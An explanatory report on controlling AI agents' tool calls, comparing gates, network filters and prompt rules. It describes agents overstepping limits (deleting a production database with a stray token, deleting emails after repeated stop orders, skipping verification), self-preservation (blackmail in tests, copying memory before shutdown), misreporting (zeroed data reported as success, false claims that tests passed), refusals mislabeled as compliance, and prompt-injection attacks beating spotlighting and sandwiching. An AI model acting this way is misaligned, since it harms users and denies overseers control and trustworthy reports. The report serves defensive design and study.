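# Controlling the individual tool calls of AI agents, compared with network filters and prompt instructions

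## How an agent's tool call becomes an action, and six ways it does harm

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model only produces text. To send an email or delete a file, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes the request and returns the result to the model. People now use agents to sort their mail, write software and administer servers, often for hours with nobody watching.

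The operator, the person or company that deploys an agent, can limit it in several ways. A prompt-level guardrail is an instruction to the model, or a filter on the text it reads or writes, meant to prevent harm. A network-level guardrail is a limit, set outside the agent, on the connections the agent's programs can make. A tool-call gate is a check that allows, refuses or holds a proposed tool call before it runs. All three can affect the same tool call, but they act at different moments and with different information about it, which largely determines which harms each can prevent.

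### From the model's text to a changed record

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, reproduces the request that deleted it almost in full. The stages leading up to such a request are much the same in any coding agent, so this call serves as the example here.

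The harness begins each turn of the loop by sending the model all its input: standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier calls. This must all fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. The model replies with text that may include an explanation for the user and a tool call. Here, the call would have named the tool that runs terminal commands and given one long command as its argument, with the database still unchanged at that point.

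The harness then finds the call in the reply and looks up the tool. Many harnesses check permission at this stage. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness that developers can build into other software, writes the check as a function

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

where T stands for the tools, A for their possible arguments, Σ for the state of the running system and P for the permission policy in force. PROMPT means that the harness holds the call and asks for confirmation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a narrower gate with two verdicts:

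g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

These gates don't call a language model or write any data, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. When a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a structured refusal instead of a result. The model can then plan again, and it may propose a different call with the same effect.

If the check passes, or if the harness has none, the tool runs. The PocketOS command started curl, a common program for sending web requests. Curl opened an encrypted connection to Railway's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. It then sent a POST request, the type that programs generally use to submit or change data, over that connection. A header in the request contained an API token, a secret string that the service uses to determine the sender's permissions.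 The body contained the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`, and the identifier of a volume, a unit of storage.

Railway's servers accepted the API token and deleted the volume. According to Abdelwahab, deployment scripts had relied for years on this arrangement, in which the caller authenticates and names an operation, and the service runs it. The harness then receives the service's response and adds it to the model's context, and the loop continues.

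Instructions act at the start of this path. They are part of the text the model reads before it replies, so they change how likely it is to write a dangerous call, but they can't stop a call once it is written. Filters on what the model reads also act at this stage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of one way to run the company's coding agent, describes a scanner that checks tool results for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the model receives the results.

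A tool-call gate acts after the model has written a call and before the call runs. It sits inside the harness and can read the tool's name and all the arguments, but if the tool accepts any terminal command, the gate has little more than a string to interpret. Network-level guardrails act later, when the request leaves the machine. A host filter decides by destination name or address and does not read the request. A request-reading proxy decrypts outgoing requests and can judge their method, path and body. A host filter could have judged the PocketOS request only by Railway's name, while a request-reading proxy could also have read the word `volumeDelete`.

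Once a call has passed the network, only the tool and the service can still limit what it does. Some services offer a soft delete, which the user can undo for a fixed period. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API request that the agent sent took effect immediately. A policy-permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one the operator's rules forbid. Many ordinary tools are policy-permissive, if only because their developers couldn't know each operator's rules. *NOMOS* (2026), on turning written policies into gates, describes the resulting failure, in which the agent appears to finish its task but breaks the policy on the way, and the tool returns no error.

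A gate cannot enforce some rules by checking only the current call. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an office agent may pay at most $5,000 to a vendor on file, and a gate can apply that rule to a single payment if it has the list of vendors. A rule that the user must confirm every deletion is history-dependent, meaning that its verdict also depends on earlier calls, results or approvals. The same delete call is forbidden before the confirmation and acceptable after it. *Trident* expresses its policies as finite automata, which are always in one of a limited number of states, each permitting only certain next calls with certain arguments. The gate in *NOMOS* instead keeps a store of facts taken from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims, so the model cannot add an approval to the store by writing "the user has already approved this".

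Checks also make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that a check blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous calls that it lets through. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous, and a check has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The check will block about 100 harmless calls and nine dangerous ones, and let one dangerous call through. More than 90% of the calls it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it blocks only 1% of all harmless calls.

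### Three cases from 2026

Most public information about the following cases comes from the people whose agents went wrong. A second party has confirmed the central facts only in the PocketOS case.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw in late January. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to mail, calendars and messaging apps. Boyd first had it email him a daily news digest, then gave it access to iMessage. By his account, the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged other contacts, apparently at random. Bloomberg reported this on 4 February. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) has the opening of the story, and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* has the rest.

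This is the least detailed of the three records. The story includes no log of the calls, no wording from any of the messages and no explanation of what triggered them. Steinberger's reply to Bloomberg did not address the 500 messages directly. He said that the software was not finished, that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines, and that an open-source project cannot come out "too early", as Boyd had complained this one did. Boyd later added his own security patches to his copy of the code.

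The facts have also changed in retelling. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, all 500 messages went to random contacts, whereas in Bloomberg's version the 500 went to Boyd and his wife, and random contacts received additional messages. These are rather different faults. Sending 500 texts to one's own household is mostly a problem of quantity, while the messages to other people went to the wrong recipients.

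Summer Yue's case is better documented, at least as to what happened. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to see that AI systems act as people intend. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tried OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where it worked well. She then used it on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent started deleting emails anyway.

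Yue posted a screenshot of the exchange on 23 February, and Willison (2026) reproduced it on his blog with a description. The agent was running terminal commands on her email account, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. A comment in another command reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The commands continued. She could not halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

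The number of emails it removed is less certain. Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) gives a figure of over 200, which does not appear in the posts by Yue that he quotes. Goldman wrote that the agents deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that an agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails. The agent's message afterwards said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. Archived emails are not deleted, so the number deleted may be lower than the headlines suggest.

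The cause is even less certain. Yue attributes the failure to compaction. When a conversation outgrows the context window, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a shorter summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that the agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that she had given the instruction only in the chat, where compaction could remove it, and not in the memory file, whose contents survive. Her explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and two details fit it poorly.

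When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The answer is weak evidence either way, because her question had restated the instruction and a language model might write that even if it had not remembered. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which Yue said that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, that she might have missed something, and that she had not yet figured that part out.

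Keeping the rule somewhere that compaction does not touch would have helped if compaction removed it, but would have changed little if the rule was still in the context and the model wrote the delete commands anyway. A gate that held every delete command until Yue approved it would have worked in either case.

According to Tom's Hardware, readers responded to her attempts to stop the agent by telling her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. Presumably the harness handles that word itself but passes a sentence such as "Stop don't do anything" to the model as more text, which is no more binding than the instruction that had already failed.

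The PocketOS deletion took place on Friday 24 April. (AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reprints a trade report that gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, the day the company's founder, Jer Crane, made the deletion public.) Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. It needed an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send the single request described above, and nine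 seconds later the production database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the offices reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, so accounts that end on Saturday overstate the loss. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had cascaded through its records in a way that made the backups look unavailable.

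The two companies agree on the text of the request, and that the agent found the API token on Crane's machine. They also agree that the token had full authority over the account and that the deletion took effect at once. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours as deletions from the dashboard. The companies disagree about whether all Railway tokens have unlimited authority. Crane wrote that they do. Abdelwahab lists some that are restricted to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose.

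Crane is the only source for the rest, including what the task was, the safety rules in his project's configuration, and the text he calls the agent's confession. In that text, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted was about git, a version-control program, and did not cover databases. Press coverage emphasized this text. It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a demand for an explanation, and a model will produce a fluent explanation on demand whether or not it is true.

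In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another mass deletion, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Six classes of harm

In all three cases, the harm came from what the agent did with a service its owner already used (iMessage, an email account or a hosting company). The faults differ enough to need separate names.

Yue had allowed her agent only to read the inbox and make suggestions, so deleting was a forbidden action on an allowed service. So was `volumeDelete` at PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion. If the agent's account is right, that call also had the wrong object, because the agent meant to delete a staging volume but sent an identifier that belonged to production. Boyd's agent made the same kind of error when it messaged strangers, since he had connected it to send messages but the recipients were wrong.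 The 500 messages at home are a case of excess volume, because a single one would hardly have mattered.

A harmful sequence is a set of calls that do damage through their order or combination, even though each might be allowed on its own. Coding agents routinely read files, and at another time a request with Crane's token would have been ordinary domain maintenance. Reading the token from an unrelated file and then using it for an unintended purpose should have raised an alarm. Yue's deletions also partly fit this category, because the approval that should have come first was missing.

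These cases do not clearly show the remaining two classes, wrong destination and harmful content. An incident in Anthropic's internal log is an example of a wrong destination: an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. A destination is wrong only if the host or service should not receive the request at all. A wrong recipient within an allowed service counts as a wrong object, because the connection goes to the same place whoever the recipient is. A call belongs to the harmful content class if it is right in every other respect but does damage through the text or data it carries. Some of Boyd's messages may have belonged to this class, but their wording is not public.

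| Class of harm | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | The host or service that receives the request | An agent posts an internal script to a public code-sharing site that the company does not use. |
| Forbidden action on an allowed service | The operation | An agent that may read and label mail deletes a message. |
| Wrong object | The record, file, account or recipient | An agent deletes the production volume in place of the staging volume. |
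| Excess volume | The number of calls, or of items in a call | An agent sends 500 texts where the user wanted one. |
| Harmful sequence | The order or combination of calls | An agent reads the payroll file and then emails an outside address. |
| Harmful content | The text or data in the arguments | An agent's reply to the right customer includes another customer's home address. |

Each class is a type of fault, and a single incident can involve several. The distinction matters because a remedy for one type may not work for another. A cap of twenty messages an hour would have stopped most of the messages in Boyd's case, but a rate cap would not have protected the PocketOS database, which a single request deleted.

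They also differ in the information a check needs. The destination is in the connection, and the operation is usually in the request. The object is harder to check. The volume identifier at PocketOS began with 3d2c42fb, and nothing in such a string indicates that it belongs to production, so a check would have needed a list of production volumes or some way to look the identifier up. Detecting excess volume requires a running count, and detecting a harmful sequence requires a record of earlier calls. For harmful content, a person or program has to read the text and judge it.

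### Four causes of the same call

The six classes describe what is wrong with a call but don't explain why the model wrote it. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

Its log contains more examples of overeager behavior than of any other kind of harm. An agent is overeager when it tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized. One agent met an authentication error halfway through a task and, without telling the user, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. This closely resembles the PocketOS case, but without the deletion. Another agent, asked to "clean up old branches", built a pattern that matched branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

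Anthropic's second category is honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach. For example, it might treat a shared resource as a test resource, or a colleague's branch as its own. Some cases could count as either honest mistakes or overeagerness. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

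Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its developers had set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit to the project on GitHub. On 28 January an attacker submitted a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

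The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 was a current model, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice and that it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

The PocketOS request could have come from any of these causes. The agent might have deleted the volume because that looked like the quickest way to fix a credential error. It might have confused the environments and sent the production identifier during a legitimate cleanup of staging. It might have followed an instruction planted in a project file, or the model might have had an aim of its own and set out to damage the company. In every case, Railway's servers would receive an identical request, with the same header, operation and identifier. The causes can also combine. If the agent's own account is accurate, it was overeager in deciding to delete a volume and mistaken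 about which volume it was deleting.

A gate therefore cannot determine the cause from the call, but it can prevent the deletion without it. Anthropic likewise concludes that the defense is to block the action, whichever of the four causes is at work. This is an advantage over instructions, whose effect does depend on the cause. A sentence in the system prompt may restrain an overeager agent, but it is much less likely to restrain one that is following an attacker's text, because attackers write that text to override the operator's instructions.

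The cause matters again once the gate has refused a call. An agent that confused two volumes may only need to be told why the call was refused. An overeager agent still has its task to finish and may look for another way to do it. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. A gate on one tool is of limited use against such an agent if a second tool can produce the same effect.

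## What instructions in the prompt can and cannot prevent

An instruction such as "never delete customer data" applies to every tool the agent has, including those that nobody thought to put a gate on, because it is in the context when the model chooses a tool. The instruction makes a forbidden call less likely, by an amount that depends on the model, the wording, the length of the session and the rest of the context.

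### The forms instructions take

Operators put their most permanent instructions in the system prompt. Coding agents also read a rule file, a plain-text file that developers keep with a project, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A census of these files, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found a median length of 818 words and at least one rule in 98.2% of projects. In 79.3% of projects, some rules govern the agent's own behavior. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the files have no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed them, so a developer may never notice that the agent missed a rule.

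Users also give instructions in the conversation, such as "Ask before acting." Unlike a gate that holds calls for approval, this instruction lets the model decide whether a step needs approval, and nothing holds the call if the model is wrong.

Some instructions are warnings about text the agent is about to read. *RAISED* (2026) describes two common kinds. In the delimiting version of spotlighting, the harness wraps every tool result in special markers and adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions between the markers. In prompt sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's task after every tool result. Neither technique needs extra training or a second model, though sandwiching makes the context longer.

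The last form is a filter, a separate program that blocks or edits text it recognizes as harmful.

### Why a filter on the model's text misses tool calls

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter, checks the prompt before the model reads it and the response after the model writes it. It can look for personal data, banned topics and other unwanted content. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, published by AWS, the Amazon division that sells the filter, describes two gaps in these checks. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and the agent runs the tool with no check in between. Tool results can also influence the agent before any filter has checked them. AWS proposes also running the filter on incoming messages, on the arguments of each call before it runs, and on each result.

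Running a content filter on a tool call's arguments prevents only some of the harms, because the filter checks for objectionable text and most harmful calls contain none. It could catch a customer's home address in an outgoing email, but not the wrong volume identifier. The PocketOS request, for example, contained no personal data or banned topic. AWS's sample code also passes only plain text arguments to the filter, so it would skip a payment amount stored as a number or a list of 500 recipients.

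### Rules that the summary leaves out

Summer Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction to wait. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based a test on her case. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness summarized it and sent a scripted message that did not authorize any deletion, such as "continue".

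In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers restated the rule right after the summary, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so losing the rule explains much of the failure but not all of it. In one session they reproduce, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, and restating the rule does not correct that error.

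Models can break a rule given in the prompt after the conversation is summarized, though how often they do so varies widely. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule early in a session and later asked for something it prohibited. No model broke the rule while the full conversation was in view. Once the conversation was summarized, they broke it in 30% of runs overall, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

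In the same experiments, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models already learned in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. In tests on three models, compliance did not fall when a rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was given as a user instruction. Reinserting the rule after every summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

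More capable models also lose rules when they summarize. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules and one by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints to be kept. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements but 36.8% of their limits on what the agent should do or touch. The researchers suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. They also found that cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain why it started.

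In a log, this failure appears as a rule in an early message, a summary that omits it, and a later call that the rule forbids. It is visible only if the log includes the summaries, because a transcript of the user's messages still contains the rule after the model has stopped receiving it.

### Rules that the task outweighs

A model can also break a rule that is in its prompt. The best-known evidence is an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers had models from several companies act as agents with tools in fictional workplaces. An agent learned, for example, that its employer was about to replace it or had plans that conflicted with its assigned goal, and the scenario left it no ethical way to prevent this. In one scenario, it could blackmail the person responsible.

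According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a law firm's account of the experiment, every model misbehaved in some form. Adding simple prohibitions such as "do not blackmail" to the system prompt reduced the harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. In at least some runs, the model seems to have known the behavior was wrong. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* quotes reasoning in which Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" and then recommended it because of the threat and the lack of time. When the researchers removed the threats and the goal conflicts, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

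Those results no longer describe current models. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced its average rate of misbehavior on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and carried over better to other situations.

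A score of zero on this test is still weak evidence about other situations. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

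That follow-up looked for new failures in newer models, with 20 simulated runs per model in each scenario. In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In one of the covert runs, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success, then admitted when questioned that it had put its own assessment above "your explicit directives". Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the ten other models never interfered covertly. Many of those ten blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

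In a separate simulation, Gemini had the instruction "If the operator instructs a shutdown, comply gracefully." When the shutdown came, it first copied its memory files to a public site. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so their rates can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often such failures happen in real use. Their results do show that recent models can understand an instruction and still disobey it.

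When other considerations outweigh a rule, the agent's written reasoning typically mentions the rule, or the decision behind it, and then gives a reason to go ahead. This evidence is useful but incomplete, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. If the agent acts covertly, its final report may also omit the important step, so a reviewer has to compare the report with the record of tool calls.

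### Rules that the agent reads too loosely

Sometimes the agent appears to see no conflict between its action and the instruction, because most instructions leave something open to interpretation, such as which branches are "old" or what counts as being told to act. In the inbox test, some of the agents that deleted emails despite the restated rule may have taken "continue" as the approval they were waiting for.

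Tighter wording can help, but a model may still refuse the task. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its operator's instructions. They told the models that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of calls. Some Claude judges argued that the refusal obeyed a higher-level instruction and therefore counted as compliance. A stricter definition ruled out that reading, and Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but it then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to.

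An agent can also take a rule too far. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word rule file. One rule called for idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The two rules conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the task, but OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

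Misreadings like these are hard to find in a log because the rule is still in the context and the agent, without any sign of hesitation, writes as if the action were permitted or the work were finished. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing what the agent did with what the person who wrote the rule meant.

User complaints often lack the detail to distinguish these causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a report of a Claude Code agent that committed code despite a "never commit" rule and then invented a justification. Another agent repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules. Either agent could have misread its rules, overridden them or lost them in a summary.

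### Rules that injected text counters

With prompt injection, an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human attackers succeeded 265 times against spotlighting and 178 times against sandwiching. Both defenses leave the attacker's text in the context, where the model can still act on it.

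*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten defenses and five models, with a weaker attacker who learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. These adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, when it had no defense. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked every fixed attack on that model but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. Agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard, because it removed harmless text they needed.

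The choice of model can matter more than the defense. With no defense, only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. *AgentShield* (2026) found that spotlighting helped just one of four models and raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini by 3.3 percentage points. In its tests of two filters on several languages, the ProtectAI filter wrongly flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish texts, and Prompt-Guard missed almost every attack in every language tested.

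Attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. In the AutoDojo tests of GPT-4o-mini without a defense, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. When the user named the action, they succeeded at most 63.9% of the time. An attacker can also target the summary. Chen planted an instruction for the summarizer to omit a rule, and an optimized version raised violations from 0% to 65% in a model that had resisted the original.

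When an agent follows an injected instruction, the log usually shows a tool result followed by a call that the user's request doesn't explain. An email address or account number in that call often appears in the tool result but not in the user's messages. On an open-ended task, even this evidence is ambiguous, because the injected instruction may look like another part of the task.

### What instructions do well

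There is strong evidence that instructions can prevent overeager actions by agents. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three agents on 128 tasks each, with and without a statement of what the request authorized. Without the statement, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. With it, none of them did. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that removing the sentence that stated the authorized scope raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. They consider including such a sentence a flaw in a benchmark, because the agent matches its wording instead of inferring the limits itself. Operators can still benefit from the sentence, but should not expect an agent to infer limits that nobody has stated.

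The harness also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the same study of about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, had substantially lower rates of unrequested actions than more permissive products.

Dhuri's experiment included a situation much like the one at PocketOS, with an expired credential next to a more powerful access token. Without the rule file, the agent OpenCode used the token it found in all five runs. With the file, that token never reached the service, though in one run the agent tried a different token from a backup file and a gate blocked the request. Across all three agents tested this way, there were two forbidden attempts in 45 runs with the file and three in 45 without it. These numbers are too small to show how much the file helped, but the gate stopped all five attempts.

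Instructions also cover harms that have no ready-made control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4% to 16% of those rules had a matching control in Claude Code, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. A rule such as "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgment about what counts as a secret. With an instruction, the agent makes that judgment for every message it writes, including in situations the operator did not foresee. Instructions cost very little; in Dhuri's test, the rule file added about three cents to a three-step task for Claude Code. Better training can also make a model more likely to follow the same instruction, with no new work by the operator.

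### Writing instructions and deciding which to enforce elsewhere

1. State what the task authorizes as well as what is forbidden, and name the exact folders, accounts, recipients and environments. Explaining terms such as "staging" is not enough. In one experiment that did only that, agents still chose the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.
2. Tell the agent what to do when it is blocked: stop, report the obstacle and leave other credentials alone.
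3. Look for rules that could conflict, and state which takes priority. Then try the file on ordinary tasks, since a badly chosen rule can make the agent's work worse.
4. Put lasting rules in the system prompt or in a file that the harness reloads after every summary. Force a summary during testing and check that the rules are still in the model's input. Emphasis is a poor substitute. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, marking a rule as important and as applying to the whole session raised its survival with one summarizer from 9.1% to only 24.1%.
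5. For each rule, ask what a single violation would cost. If it could destroy data, spend money, expose a secret or reach outsiders, enforce the rule outside the model too. Keep the written version, so that the agent has less reason to attempt the call.
6. Work out what the outside check needs to know. A fixed rule can block "never run npm publish", and a harness can hold commits for approval under "commit and push only when asked". "Never commit secrets" needs a scanner that reads the files. "Delete the team only after all members have shut down" needs a program that can look up their current state. If no program can make the decision, give it to a person when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise treat the rule as advice that the agent may not follow.

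## What network filters can and cannot prevent

Unlike a prompt instruction, a network filter blocks any connection the operator has forbidden, whether or not the model cooperates. The more of each request the filter can read, the more harms it can prevent.

### From no network to reading every request

The coarsest limit is to give the agent's programs no network access. Many operators run agents in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel. An operator can start a container with networking switched off. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely, a program inside such a container cannot look up a server's address or connect directly to another machine.

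Few agents can work without a network connection, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and the harness has to reach it. The guide therefore describes leaving one opening, a local channel to a proxy outside the container. A proxy is a program that makes connections for other programs, so it can also block connections. In practice, "no network" often means that the agent can reach only its model.

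An address filter compares the server's numeric address with a list of ranges. *Network policies*, from the container software company Docker, documents an experimental filter for agents. As of March 2026, the filter allowed all traffic by default except to private networks, the machine itself and cloud metadata services, which can supply credentials to programs on a cloud machine. Address rules work well for blocking private networks, whose ranges are fixed, but poorly for public services, because a large hosting provider may serve many unrelated sites from one address and may change that address without notice.

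A host filter allows or blocks a connection based on the server's name. The agent's program asks a proxy to connect it to a host, and the proxy checks the host's name against its list. If the host is allowed, the proxy opens the connection and passes data both ways without reading it.

The proxy can't read encrypted data, and nearly all web traffic is encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind addresses that start with "https". The program and the server first agree on secret keys, and then the program encrypts the whole request, including the path, headers and body. The server's numeric address stays readable because the network needs it to deliver the data. The proxy also receives the host name, because the program has to tell it where to connect.

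A request-reading proxy gets around this by splitting the connection in two:

1. The program tries to open an encrypted connection to the server, and the proxy answers in the server's place.
2. The proxy presents a certificate, a signed file that vouches for a server's identity. The proxy has signed this one itself.
3. The program would normally reject that certificate. It accepts it because the operator has added the proxy's own certificate authority, the identity that signs its certificates, to the list that the agent's machine trusts.
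4. The program encrypts the request with keys it shares with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request and applies its rules to the method, path, headers and body.
5. If the request passes, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real server and sends the request on.

A proxy that decrypts traffic doesn't necessarily filter it by content. Docker's proxy decrypts most connections with its own certificate, partly to add login credentials, but its policies use only the host, port and address. An operator should check which parts of a request a product's rules can use before relying on it to "inspect" encrypted traffic.

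### Making the filter impossible to skip

Operators often route programs through a proxy by putting the proxy's address in an environment variable such as HTTPS_PROXY, but this works only for programs written to use the variable. Curl, git and the package installers pip and npm use it. The fetch function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default and connects directly.

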